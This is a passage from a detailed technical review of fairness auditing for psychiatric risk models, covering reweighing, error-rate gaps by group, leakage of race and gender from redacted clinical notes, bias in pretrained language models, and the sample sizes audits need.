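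Mosteiro and colleagues concluded that gender unfairly influenced the model. Their measures show that predictions differed between men and women, but not that the gender field caused the difference. To test that, they could have removed the field and retrained the model, or switched its value and checked whether the predictions changed. They also don't report how often men and women continued to receive the drugs, although their results allow a rough estimate. When two groups have equal error rates, the gap in predictions equals the gap in outcomes multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR). After reweighing, the logistic regression had nearly equal error rates, and its balanced accuracy implies that TPR − FPR was 0.66. A gap of 0.066 in predictions therefore suggests a gap of about 0.10 in outcomes.

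So even a perfect model would have had a statistical parity difference of about −0.10, close to the −0.110 that the authors set out to correct. The gaps in error rates are better evidence of unequal treatment by the model, and they were small. None of this shows that staff prescribed the drugs fairly. Previous research on gender and benzodiazepines is mixed, and differences in length of stay could affect these labels as they could the violence labels.

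### What reweighing does

Reweighing gives each training case this weight:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group and outcome)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. On the invented ward, half the patients are men and 15% of all patients are violent, so violent men would make up 7.5% of the data if sex and violence were unrelated. They actually make up 10%, so each gets a weight of 0.75. Violent women make up 5%, so each gets a weight of 1.5. Non-violent men get a weight of 1.06 and non-violent women 0.94. These weights leave the records and labels unchanged, but each group now counts as having 15 violent patients in 100, so the model gains nothing from learning that men are violent more often.

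At Utrecht, reweighing raised the disparate impact of the logistic regression by 0.075 on average and had no clear effect on balanced accuracy. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to check whether such an improvement in equality harms one of the groups. The study simulated thousands of datasets in which every label was correct. When the smaller group had the outcome more often (13.5% against 10%), reweighing raised that group's rate of missed cases by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members, while overall accuracy hardly changed. About three-quarters of the improvement in equality came from this increase and a quarter from better detection in the other group.

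Mosteiro and colleagues report only differences and ratios between men and women, so a reader can't tell whether predictions improved for one gender or got worse for the other. For violence prediction at Utrecht, where men have the higher recorded rate, reweighing would probably make the model miss more violent men. That may be acceptable if staff over-report men's violence, since the weights would then partly correct for errors in the labels.

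### Aggression in Toronto

*Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care* describes a larger audit at the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health (CAMH), a psychiatric hospital in Toronto. Researchers trained models on the structured records of 17,703 patients who received acute care there between January 2016 and May 2022. The best model was a random forest with an AUC of 0.812. The researchers compared true and false positive rates between groups to test for equalised odds, a standard that combines equal opportunity with predictive equality.

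None of the model's inputs came from clinical notes. According to the preprint's *Supplementary methods*, patients who answered "Other" to questions such as gender or housing could describe themselves in free text, which the team sorted into fixed categories by hand. The supplement reproduces a diagram caption from an earlier paper that mentions narrative notes, but it describes no step for processing them.

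These are the rates for some of the groups. The first column of figures follows from the supplement's counts of patients.

| Group | Patients with an incident | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | 6.7% | 8.0% | 37.8% |
| Black | 7.1% | 6.9% | 28.3% |
| White | 3.6% | 4.0% | 30.7% |
| Men | 5.0% | 5.4% | 32.1% |
| Women | 3.3% | 4.3% | 34.3% |
| Arrived with police | 8.3% | 9.4% | 41.7% |
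| Arrived with friends or family | 2.4% | 2.6% | 21.9% |
| Unstable housing or none | 6.5% | 8.3% | 45.8% |
| Own home | 2.9% | 3.3% | 29.0% |

False positive rates were higher in groups with more recorded incidents. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) explains why we should expect this. If a risk score is calibrated, so that a score of 10% means a 10% risk in every group, groups with different base rates will in general have different false positive rates. The paper concludes that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness. On that view, much of the Toronto table reflects only that some groups had more incidents.

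This explanation seems reasonable for patients who arrived with police. The model flagged them more often whether or not they became aggressive, as one would expect if their scores were higher overall. The explanation fits the results for Black patients less well. The model falsely flagged them 1.7 times as often as White patients but identified a slightly smaller share of their actual incidents, whereas higher scores alone would have raised both rates. The model also ranked Black patients less accurately, with an AUC of 0.779 against 0.816 for White patients, so its inputs seem to have been less informative for them.

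Nurses' ratings were less accurate for some of the same groups. Psychiatric News (2024) reported on a Toronto study of the Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression, a scale on which nurses score things like irritability and "negative attitude" to predict aggression over the next 24 hours. The scores matched what happened in 76% of cases. Before adjustment for other factors, they were much less accurate for Black patients, patients brought in by police and those in supported or unstable housing. Part of the problem may lie in how staff judge these patients' behaviour, and staff also record the incidents used as labels.

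The dataset is large, but the hospital had no recorded race for 17% of patients and no mode of arrival for 29%. Incidents were a little more common among patients without a recorded race (5.1%) than overall (4.3%), but the audit gives no error rates for these patients. Some groups were also very small. The true positive rate for Latin American patients was 38.5%, which is consistent with the model flagging 5 of 13 incidents. If so, one more correct flag would have raised the rate by almost 8 percentage points.

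Audits like this are not yet routine. Dolatabadi and colleagues also used structured data to build their model for Ontario wards, but they left the study of its effects on equity to future work.

### What carries over to notes

Bellamy and colleagues designed AIF360 for tables in which the user names the columns for inputs, labels and protected attributes, but none of the five formulas depends on what the model used as input. For a violence model trained on notes, like that of Menger and colleagues, an auditor could compute all five measures from the patient's sex, the incident record and the model's flag. Reweighing can also be used, since the weights depend only on group and outcome.

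When an auditor finds a gap, its source is harder to trace in a text model than in one built on structured data. The final Utrecht benzodiazepine dataset had 38 variables. In the logistic regression, gender has a single weight, which an auditor can read off or remove. The auditor can also compare every other variable between men and women to find possible proxies. In a text model, thousands of words can each contribute a little information about gender.

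Suppose a note contains twenty words that are each 1.2 times as common in notes about men as in notes about women. Checking the words one by one would reveal nothing remarkable. But if the words occurred independently, together they would multiply the odds that the patient is a man by about 38 (1.2 to the power of 20). In real notes, many of these words would carry overlapping information and other words would be more common in notes about women, so the figure would be lower. It could still be high enough for a model to infer gender without any obvious proxy.

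Some attributes appear only in prose, so an auditor can't compute group measures for them. Mr A.'s record, for example, had no field for religion or first language. A researcher could search the notes for such details, but would find only the patients whose clinicians had mentioned them. Clinicians are more likely to mention a patient's religion when it has come up as a problem, for instance in a delusion, than when the patient simply goes to church. Comparing "religious" patients with the rest would then partly mean comparing patients with different kinds of illness.

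The writer's attitude is also part of the input. It enters structured data too, for example through the "negative attitude" item on the nurses' scale. But that item has its own field, so an auditor can compare its average between Black and White patients who had no incident, or retrain the model without it. In notes, attitude is spread across word choice, omissions and the space given to a refusal of medication.

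Finally, an auditor of a model built on structured data can look for patients who match on every field except gender and compare their scores. No two patients have the same notes, so an auditor of a text model would have to create the matching patient by editing a note.

### Leaving the attribute out

A developer might try to avoid all this by withholding the protected attribute from the model, an approach called fairness through unawareness. It fails even with structured data. Suppose police brought in 60 of the 100 men on a ward and 20 of the 100 women. A model that has no gender field but flags everyone brought in by police will flag three times as many men as women. In mortgage lending, Ionescu and colleagues cite evidence that automated systems supposedly blind to race still approve fewer applications from minority applicants.

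Unawareness can also make predictions worse. On the ward from the start of this section, 20% of men and 10% of women were violent. A model with no gender field and no other information would give everyone a risk of 15%, which is too high for the women and too low for the men.

With structured data, an auditor can at least detect when unawareness has failed. Cross-tabulating arrival mode with gender quickly shows that the police field is a proxy for gender, and the hospital can then decide whether the field is useful enough to keep. The hospital can also train a second model to predict gender from all the remaining fields, in case several weak proxies reveal it in combination.

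Leaving out the gender field achieves almost nothing with notes, because the text still contains words like "he" and "his sister". Deleting such words helps less than it seems to, for the reason shown in the twenty-word example, and researchers have recovered patients' race from notes after removing explicit mentions of it. The Utrecht violence model, which falsely flagged men more often than women, was trained on notes and never had gender as a separate input. A developer could truthfully say that such a model has no gender variable, and anyone who checked its list of inputs would find none.

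An auditor can also train a second model to predict the protected attribute from notes, but only if the hospital has recorded that attribute for enough patients. The Utrecht benzodiazepine dataset had no field for ethnicity. If the department's notes contain clues to ethnicity, a model could pick them up, and the department would have no labels to check whether it had.

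## How notes and pretrained language models carry protected attributes

A protected attribute can reach a text-based model by two routes. The patient's notes may still reveal the attribute after the obvious words are deleted, or the language model may already associate it with certain behaviour because of the text it was pretrained on. Researchers have studied both routes mainly in general hospitals and intensive care, and much less in psychiatry.

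### The leakage test

In a leakage test, researchers train a second model to predict a protected attribute from notes. To test for race, they first delete the words that state it. They then train the model on some of the patients and use it to predict the race of the others. If 90% of the patients are White, a model that always predicts "White" is right 90% of the time, so researchers usually report the AUC, which doesn't reward such guessing.

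Another version of the test starts with an existing clinical model, such as one that predicts violence. Between reading the text and producing a score, the model computes long lists of numbers, called its internal representation. The researcher trains a simple classifier to predict race from those numbers. If the classifier succeeds, the numbers still contain information about race.

A successful test shows that the information is available, but not that the clinical model uses it. A nurse who reads that Mr A. asked about church can guess his religion and still judge his risk entirely from his pacing. To show that the model uses the information, an auditor has to change it and see whether the prediction changes.

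Failing to predict a protected attribute doesn't prove that the data contain no information about it, because a better model might have succeeded. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier attempt to predict race from notes in MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. That attempt grouped all non-White patients together and reached an AUC of only 0.62. Adam and colleagues used the same database but compared only Black and White patients, and reached 0.83.

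In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to the American Safe Harbor rule for de-identification. They argue that the rule was designed for tables of categorical data and ignores the many details in a note that correlate with the patient's identity.

### Race in redacted nursing notes

Adam and colleagues ran the most thorough leakage test on clinical notes so far. They used 668,768 nursing notes about 28,032 patients from the Boston hospital and 3.55 million about 29,807 patients from Columbia University Medical Center in New York. The patients were adults and newborns in intensive care, all self-reported as Black or White. About 10% of the Boston patients and 20% of the New York patients were Black.

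The researchers chose which words to delete by training a classifier on the original notes and looking through its most predictive terms. They removed "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White" from both sets of notes. The New York notes still contained private details, so the researchers also removed area codes, neighbourhoods and hospitals that pointed to race from that set.

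They then trained new models on the redacted text. The best one combined two classifiers based only on word counts and took all of a patient's notes together as input. Its average AUC over ten random splits of the patients was 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. It stayed above 0.7 in every group they examined, including patients with diabetes, patients with obesity and patients in each type of unit.

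Deleting more words helped only partly. Removing the common words about skin lowered the Boston AUC from 0.83 to 0.76, and removing the 25 most predictive words for each race still left it at 0.73. Many weak clues remained, as in the previous section's twenty-word example.

The researchers also asked 42 physicians to guess race from ten redacted Boston notes, five about Black patients and five about White patients. The physicians were right 54% of the time. They recognised 70% of the White patients but only 37% of the Black patients, probably because they tended to answer "White" when unsure. They described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses, and physicians who said they had "some idea" were right only 40% of the time.

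Adam and colleagues' experiment shows that physicians reading a redacted note can't reliably tell the patient's race, so informal checking of redacted notes is inadequate. It doesn't quite establish their conclusion that human experts can't detect what the models detect. They chose four notes that the model had classified correctly, four that it had got wrong and two on which it was undecided, so the model would also have scored about 50% on these ten notes. The best models also had more to work with than the physicians, since they were given on average 24 notes per patient in Boston and had been trained on thousands of labelled patients.

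Finally, the researchers tested whether hidden information about race could affect a treatment recommendation. They used real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults and randomly assigned an imaginary condition that called for treatment to half the patients. They then simulated treatment decisions in which White patients with the condition were treated more often than Black patients with it, for example 80% versus 70%. They trained a model to predict treatment from the redacted notes and whether the patient had the condition.

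When the training data had a gap of 10 percentage points, the model recommended treatment about 3 points less often for Black patients, and the difference rose to nearly 10 points when the gap was 30. About a third of the bias passed into the recommendations, even though the model was given no race field and no explicit mention of race.

Because the condition was random, the notes could help this model only by revealing race. In a real task, a model may rely on race less, because notes also contain clinical information that predicts the outcome, or more, if clinicians' decisions are more biased than in the simulation. The "about a third" figure therefore can't be applied to a hospital's own model.

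Nobody appears to have published the same test on psychiatric notes, where the result could be higher or lower. Psychiatric nurses have less reason to describe patients' skin, which provided some of the strongest signals in intensive care, but they write more about families, beliefs and behaviour.

### What gives race away

The most predictive words in the two hospitals fall into groups that call for different responses.

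| Kind of signal | Pointed to a Black patient | Pointed to a White patient |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | sickle (cell), hypertension, asthma, obese | hypothyroidism, anxiety |
| Personal and family details | (family) members, Baptist, Bible | husband, spouse, Russian, kosher, Hebrew |
| Skin | Mongolian (spot, a newborn's birthmark) | reddened, pale, bruising, rash |
| Judgement | difficult, demanding | "loving and caring" |

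Illness is the hardest signal to remove, because a clinical model needs it. Sickle cell disease is more common among Black patients, and a model without this information would give worse predictions for them. In psychiatry, the main diagnosis also carries information about both race and illness. In the emergency notes that Valentine and colleagues studied, 36% of the Black patients had a diagnosis of schizophrenia or a related disorder, compared with 21% of the White patients. The diagnosis raises the odds that a patient is Black rather than White by a factor of about 1.7, but no developer of a violence or readmission model would delete it. Misdiagnosis may explain part of the difference, which makes this diagnosis a less reliable guide to a patient's illness than a diagnosis of sickle cell disease. Chen and colleagues found that the topics of psychiatric notes also differ between racial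 groups.

Personal details reflect both the patients' lives and what nurses choose to record. More of the White women in Boston were married, so "husband" was bound to appear more often in their notes. But among married women, it appeared in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. For "family members", the figures were 14% and 22%. Visits from husbands may have differed, or nurses may have described the same visitors differently. The question about church and the mother who needs an interpreter are signals of this kind in Mr A.'s note. A discharge planner may need both details, but they are probably unnecessary for predicting violence.

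The difference in words about skin suggests a gap in care. Bruising and redness matter in any patient who can't move, and there is no medical reason for them to be rarer in Black patients. Adam and colleagues point out that dermatology textbooks show few examples on dark skin, so nurses may be missing the signs. The absence of these words then carries information about race, which a filter can't remove by deleting words. Psychiatry may have a similar gap, since anxiety was discussed more often in White patients' notes. The researchers link this difference to the underdiagnosis of anxiety disorders in Black people.

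The meaning of judgemental words depends on context. "Difficult" appeared in the notes of 27.9% of Black and 24.9% of White patients in Boston. Part of the difference came from "difficult stick", meaning a patient whose veins are hard to find, but "very difficult" was also more common in Black patients' notes. In New York, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black and 0.5% of White patients. Positive judgements also affected one of the models, which changed its prediction from Black to White when the researchers added a sentence calling the family "loving and caring".

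### Doubt and disapproval in clinical notes

In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) studied judgemental wording on a much larger scale. They searched 13 million notes about 1.5 million patients in a Johns Hopkins health system for language that undermines a patient's credibility. Some terms, such as "claims", "insists" or "malingering", cast doubt on the patient's honesty. Others, such as "poor historian", cast doubt on their ability to give an accurate account.

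The researchers trained a language model on 2,337 excerpts that people had labelled in context, because simple word counts cannot distinguish different uses of the same word. "He insists he has stopped drinking" expresses doubt about what the patient says, whereas "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" does not. The model classified 92% of test excerpts correctly.

| Language in the note | Black patients | Hispanic patients | Asian patients |
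|---|---|---|---|
| Undermines credibility | 1.29 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Doubts honesty | 1.16 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Doubts competence | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Supports credibility | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.30 |

These are odds ratios relative to White patients, so 1.29 means that the odds of such language were 29% higher, after adjustment for age, gender, insurance, use of an interpreter, substance use, severe mental illness, type of clinician and department. The adjustment did not include dementia or acute confusion, so "poor historian" may be accurate in some cases. Those conditions less easily explain the difference in language about honesty.

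The language appeared in only about 1.1% of notes about Black patients and 0.7% of notes about White patients. It is almost useless for inferring a patient's race, because about 99 notes in 100 contain none of it. It matters more if a model learns that "claims" or "insists" predicts a bad outcome. The model will then raise the scores of patients whom clinicians doubt, and those patients are disproportionately Black.

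*Negative Patient Descriptors* (Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger difference from a broader search. Black patients at an academic medical center had 2.54 times the odds of having at least one negative descriptor in their notes, from a list that included "refused", "agitated", "aggressive" and "angry". In psychiatry, these words are also ordinary clinical vocabulary. "Aggressive" and "angry" were among the terms most consistently linked to later violence at Utrecht, so deleting them to remove possible prejudice would also remove some of the best evidence of risk.

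*Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* (Xue, Chayko and Singh, 2026) labelled 754 hospital notes from a newer version of the MIMIC database for stigmatising language. Of these, 366 concerned gender-expansive patients, meaning people whose gender identity or expression falls outside the conventional male and female categories, including transgender and nonbinary people. Stigmatising language appeared in 62.3% of those notes and in 25.5% of the comparison notes.

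Much of the difference came from misgendering, which means using pronouns or other gendered words that contradict the patient's identity. When Xue and colleagues left misgendering out, the figure for gender-expansive patients was 41.8%. After adjustment for race, age and primary language, these patients' notes still had about twice the odds of containing stigmatising language (odds ratio 2.12).

The study counted phrases such as "Pt agitated" and "medication non-compliance" as stigmatising, and it did not adjust for diagnosis. If more of the gender-expansive patients were in hospital because of a psychiatric crisis, some of these descriptions could be accurate. The researchers found these patients by searching for words such as "transgender", so they missed those whose notes never mention their identity.

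Misgendering can also reveal that a patient is transgender. If the writer of a note switches between "he" and "she" for the same patient, the inconsistency remains even after a developer deletes the word "transgender". Replacing every pronoun with a neutral one would remove that clue, but not other gendered words such as "male" or a former name that the de-identification software missed.

### Evidence from psychiatric notes

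Studies of wording in psychiatric notes are few and mostly small. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* (Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on stigmatising language up to April 2022 and found nine studies, only one of them from psychiatry. That study covered 1,608 notes by 55 nurses on a psychiatric unit in Ontario but did not report the patients' race. It scored 242 different words for tone, and eight were negative, including "irritable", "agitated" and "dismissive".

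Newer findings are mixed. *Words Matter* (2026), a content analysis of mental health records, found no significant association between negative language and the patient's ethnicity or gender. Negative language was much more strongly associated with the writer's profession. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.41 for profession, 0.09 for gender and 0.05 for ethnicity.

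This null result is compatible with the findings from general hospitals. Beach and colleagues' published counts for Black and White patients correspond to a Cramér's V of only about 0.02, which they could detect because they had millions of notes. A small study could easily miss a difference of that size. Still, *Words Matter* suggests that ethnicity is not among the main influences on tone in the records it covered.

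Clinical notes can contain more negative language because a patient has a psychiatric diagnosis. *Physician Attitudes Embedded Within Electronic Medical Records* (2026) compared one note each for 511 patients with serious mental illness and 511 similar patients without it. Negative language appeared in 18.0% of the notes for patients with serious mental illness and 11.7% of the notes for the others. About four in five patients in each group were Black, so race does not explain the difference. Models used across a whole hospital may learn to associate mental illness with disapproval.

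Valentine and colleagues, who have the largest psychiatric dataset, found only small average differences in tone between racial groups. Notes about Black patients contained no more negative sentences than notes about other groups, averaging 6.6 against 7.1 for Asian patients. But they were also shorter, at 27.1 sentences against 30.1, so a slightly higher share of their sentences was negative. Differences between racial groups accounted for less than 1% of the variation in length and about 0.2% of the variation in the share of negative sentences.

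A model could therefore learn very little about a patient's race from either measure alone. The measurements also contain some error. Two of the researchers checked 90 sentences and found that 78% of those the language model had labelled negative were negative, and that it had identified 70% of the negative sentences.

None of these studies tests whether a model can recover race or gender from psychiatric notes after redaction. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust plans to measure biases related to gender and severe mental illness in its records through a project called *Understanding Biases in Clinical Notes Based on Gender and SMI Diagnosis*. The project has so far published only a description.

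### Associations learned before training

The second route is pretraining, which happens before a model is trained on a hospital's notes. Developers pretrain models such as BERT by hiding words in a large body of text and having the model predict them. The model learns associations from this text, including prejudiced ones, and it already has them when a hospital starts to fine-tune it.

In an early demonstration, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020, *Hurtful Words*) had SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, complete a sentence adapted from a real clinical note. The sentence described a patient who "became belligerent and violent" and was then "sent to" a place that the model had to fill in. The model filled in "hospital" when the patient was "white" or "caucasian", but "prison" when the patient was "black", "african" or "african american".

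SciBERT had not been trained on the hospital's notes, so the association can't have come from them. One sentence doesn't show how common such associations are. The researchers also continued SciBERT's training on about two million notes from the Boston database and built classifiers for 57 tasks, which involved predicting death in hospital and identifying diagnoses. They found significant performance gaps by gender, language, ethnicity and insurance, often in favour of the majority group. Hospital records and real differences in illness could also produce such gaps, so the results don't show how much pretraining contributed. Other researchers have found gender bias in embeddings used to study depression.

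A later audit, *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026), tried to distinguish the demographic associations already in a model's training text from those the model adds. ClinicalBERT is a version of BERT further trained on the same Boston database. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female" or "White male", hid a word, and measured how the description changed the probability of words such as "agitated", "refused" and "agreed".

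ClinicalBERT gave "requested" and "agreed" a lower probability for Black men and Black women than for White men, and these were the clearest results. It gave "agitated" a lower probability for Black patients but a higher one for Hispanic and Asian men, so it did not describe every minority more negatively.

Soetan then compared these shifts with how often each word appears in notes about each group. "Refused" appeared about twice as often in notes about Black patients as in those about White patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women. Soetan reports that 21 of 32 significant findings (65.6%) ran in the opposite direction to the word counts, and concludes that most of the bias arises inside the model.

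There are good reasons to doubt that conclusion. The paper lists only 17 significant findings, not 32. It reports that all 17 survived a correction for multiple comparisons, but some have p-values of 0.050, which could survive only if the correction left out all the comparisons that were not significant. The word counts also seem to come from very small samples. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 words, which is the rate one occurrence would give in a sample of about 2,100 words. By the same reasoning, the samples had about 2,400 words for Hispanic patients and about 13,000 for Black patients.

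Overall word frequency is also a poor benchmark for a prediction in one sentence. Soetan acknowledges that a phrase such as "the Black female patient" is probably rare in the original notes, so the unusual wording may partly explain the model's predictions. The audit provides reasonable evidence that race changes ClinicalBERT's predictions for a few words. It does not show that the model created most of these associations, so it only weakly supports Soetan's advice that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough.

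The two kinds of leak can combine. If a hospital removes "Black" from its notes, the word can no longer trigger an association learned in pretraining, but a proxy for race may still trigger it. Fill-in-the-blank tests can't show whether this happens in a finished violence-prediction model, because they test single words rather than risk scores.

### From available to used

One way to test whether a model uses a protected attribute is to intervene inside the model. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, did this with two versions of Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal representation into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject.

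They first ran a leakage test on discharge summaries from the Boston database. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, but a single feature separated Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. The feature responded to "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

The researchers then turned the feature up while the model read summaries of 500 hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. None of the models' explanations for their answers mentioned race as a reason.

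This shows that the feature can affect a judgement about violence, but race alone may not have caused the change. The same feature responds to gunshot wounds and arrests, so strengthening it may have suggested violence directly. The intervention also made the feature much stronger than an ordinary note might.

Results on more realistic tasks were far weaker. Ahsan and Wallace gave the models patient summaries that stated race and asked whether the patients were at risk of conditions such as cocaine abuse. The stated race had a small but statistically significant effect on the answers. But switching off all the features the researchers had identified as racial changed the models' preference for "yes" or "no" by less than 3%. They suggest that in complex notes, information about race is spread out and mixed with clinical information. A feature that reveals race in a leakage test may therefore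 contribute little to a clinical prediction.

An audit can also check, before any clinical model is trained, which attributes the model could use as shortcuts to predict the outcome. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called G-AUDIT, which measures each attribute's detectability and utility. Detectability is how well a model can recover the attribute from the input, as in a leakage test, and utility is how much the attribute reveals about the outcome. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both are high.

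Utility is based on mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the outcome once the attribute is known:

utility = H(outcome) − H(outcome given attribute)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. In the Utrecht violence data, 9.9% of admission periods have a violent label, which gives an entropy of 0.467 bits. Knowing the patient's sex lowers the average entropy to 0.462 bits. The utility of sex is therefore about 0.005 bits, or 1% of the original uncertainty. The detectability of sex must be very high, because the notes are full of pronouns.

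So knowing a patient's sex alone would do little to help a model predict violence at Utrecht. Error rates can still differ by sex, as the extra false alarms for men there show, so an auditor has to measure error rates separately.

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to 5,201 excerpts from Johns Hopkins notes, each containing a potentially stigmatising word with ten words on either side. The three tasks were to classify how the clinician had used words about compliance, credibility, or appearance and demeanour. The attributes were the patient's race, the patient's sex and the clinical specialty. Specialty had a higher utility than race or sex in the tasks on compliance and on appearance and demeanour. All three attributes had low utility in the credibility task, although sex was easier to detect there than in the other two.

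This is evidence against assuming that a model which can detect race will mainly rely on race. Writing habits differ between specialties, and recognising the department may help a model more than detecting race. Earlier work on the same excerpts also suggested this, since models for those two tasks seemed to encode race and sex no more than their reliance on specialty would explain.

This result is limited in scope, though. An excerpt of about twenty words leaks much less than a patient's full record, and the task was to classify language, not to predict patient outcomes. G-AUDIT also examines a dataset, so it can't show what any particular model learned.

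Specialty can also carry information about gender and race. In this dataset, all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that relies on specialty can therefore still treat groups differently.

In a psychiatric hospital, the ward and the writer's profession could have the same effect, because both influence what a note contains. An auditor should therefore test for them alongside race and sex, which is usually easy because hospitals already record ward and profession.

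## Comparing error rates between groups of patients

A leakage test shows what a model could infer about a patient. Finding out whether the model makes more mistakes about one group than another requires counting its mistakes in each group, which few researchers working on mental health text have done. *Gender Bias When Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Anorexia Nervosa* cites a review of 52 articles on language processing in mental health, none of which broke down its results by demographic group.

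### How to run the comparison

The auditor starts by linking each note to a protected attribute. The attribute usually comes from structured data, so Mr A.'s patient number would connect his note to a gender field and, at some hospitals, to a race field. If patients have several notes, the auditor also has to choose between counting notes and counting patients. Counting notes gives more weight to patients who come back often.

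Next, before looking at the test patients, the auditor sets the threshold, which should be the one the ward will use. If staff will respond to scores above 0.25, a gap in error rates between men and women at 0.5 matters little, because the gap can shrink, grow or change direction as the threshold moves.

The auditor then calculates the true and false positive rates for each group, with a confidence interval around each. The simplest 95% interval is:

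rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of patients used to calculate the rate. For a true positive rate, n includes only patients who had the outcome, so it can be tiny even in a large dataset.

The gap between groups needs its own confidence interval, because the gap can be statistically significant even when the two groups' intervals overlap. For example, if each rate is uncertain by ±0.10, the gap is uncertain by ±0.14 (√(0.10² + 0.10²)), so a gap of 0.17 would be significant although the intervals overlap. These formulas assume that every case is a different person. When some patients appear several times, the auditor can instead use a bootstrap, which means redrawing patients at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculating the gap, about a thousand times.

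*Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, a study of suicide-risk models, explains why a model's AUC tends to be slightly lower within a group than overall. If groups differ in risk, group membership helps to rank patients overall but not within one group. Auditors should therefore compare a group's AUC with those of other groups rather than with the overall AUC.

A single split into training and test data may give an unrepresentative result by chance, so the auditor repeats the training and comparison over several random splits, keeping all of a patient's notes in the same set. If a gap persists, the auditor looks for its cause. One group may have the outcome more often, have less written about its patients, attend different departments or have less reliable labels. The best way to test a suspected cause is to change only that factor, retrain the model and measure the gap again.

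### Readmission in New England

Chen and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind on psychiatric text, using 4,214 notes from 3,202 patients' hospital stays between 2011 and 2015. They first used a 50-topic model to see how the notes differed between groups. Anxiety and chronic pain were more prominent in White patients' notes, and psychosis in those of Black, Hispanic and Asian patients. Men's notes scored higher for substance abuse (0.024 against 0.015 for women), while women's scored higher for treatment-resistant depression (0.025 against 0.015 for men). Anxiety was more prominent in the notes of privately insured patients, and substance abuse in those of publicly insured patients.

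The researchers then trained a logistic regression on the 5,000 most frequent words to predict readmission within 30 days. They repeated this over 50 random splits, each time training on 80% of the data and testing on the rest. They calculated each group's error rate, the share of all predictions that were wrong. They compared the groups with Tukey's range test, which adjusts for the number of comparisons.

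Black patients had the highest error rate of any racial group, and women had a higher error rate than men, but neither difference was statistically significant. Only the difference by insurance was significant, and privately insured patients had the highest error rate. When the researchers predicted deaths in intensive care, publicly insured patients had the highest error rate instead.

Their explanation doesn't fit these results. They suggest that notes work better for the group that uses a service more regularly, which they take to be privately insured patients in psychiatry and publicly insured patients in intensive care. But those are the groups with the most errors.

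Differences in base rates are a simpler explanation. Suppose 15% of privately insured and 10% of publicly insured patients are readmitted within a month. A model that never predicts readmission is then wrong about 15% of the first group and 10% of the second. In the real data, privately insured patients were readmitted more often, and publicly insured patients died more often in intensive care. Base rates alone could therefore produce both insurance gaps in the direction observed. Comparing true and false positive rates separately would help show whether anything else contributed.

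### Too few patients to tell

The result for race does not show that the model treated racial groups equally. Suppose that 320 of the 3,202 patients were Black, and that the model was wrong about 20% of them and 15% of everyone else. Even if every patient served once as a test case, the 5-point gap would have a margin of error of about ±4.6 points, and about four in ten studies of this size would not find the gap statistically significant.

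*Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* contains an example of this misreading. It describes a model for teenagers, based on a questionnaire rather than notes, as showing "good fairness" across race. The model's AUC was 0.79 for Black and 0.82 for White adolescents, a difference of −0.03 with an interval from −0.06 to 0.02. The data are compatible with no gap, but also with a gap twice as large as the estimate. The study included 36,603 Black adolescents, but only 200 of them attempted suicide.

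It is better to decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable, and to call the model fair on that measure only if the whole interval falls within that limit. With a limit of 0.05, the study of teenagers would be inconclusive.

Violence prediction has the same problem. If a hospital held back a tenth of the Utrecht admission periods for testing, the test set would contain about 17 violent periods for women and 26 for men. If the model's measured true positive rate for women were 0.6, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 17), or about ±0.23, so the real rate could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.83. A model that caught 80% of the men's violent periods and 60% of the women's would have a serious gap, but the audit would probably not find it statistically significant.

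False positive rates are much easier to measure, because about 200 of the women's observation periods would be free of violence. A rate of 10% would be uncertain by only ±4 percentage points. An audit may detect a difference between groups in false positive rates but overlook one in false negative rates, simply because more patients do not have the outcome than do.

Rotating the test set so that every period is tested once would use all 166 violent periods among women and narrow the interval for their true positive rate to about ±0.07. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take 369 violent periods, or about 4,900 women's periods in all, more than twice as many as the dataset contains.

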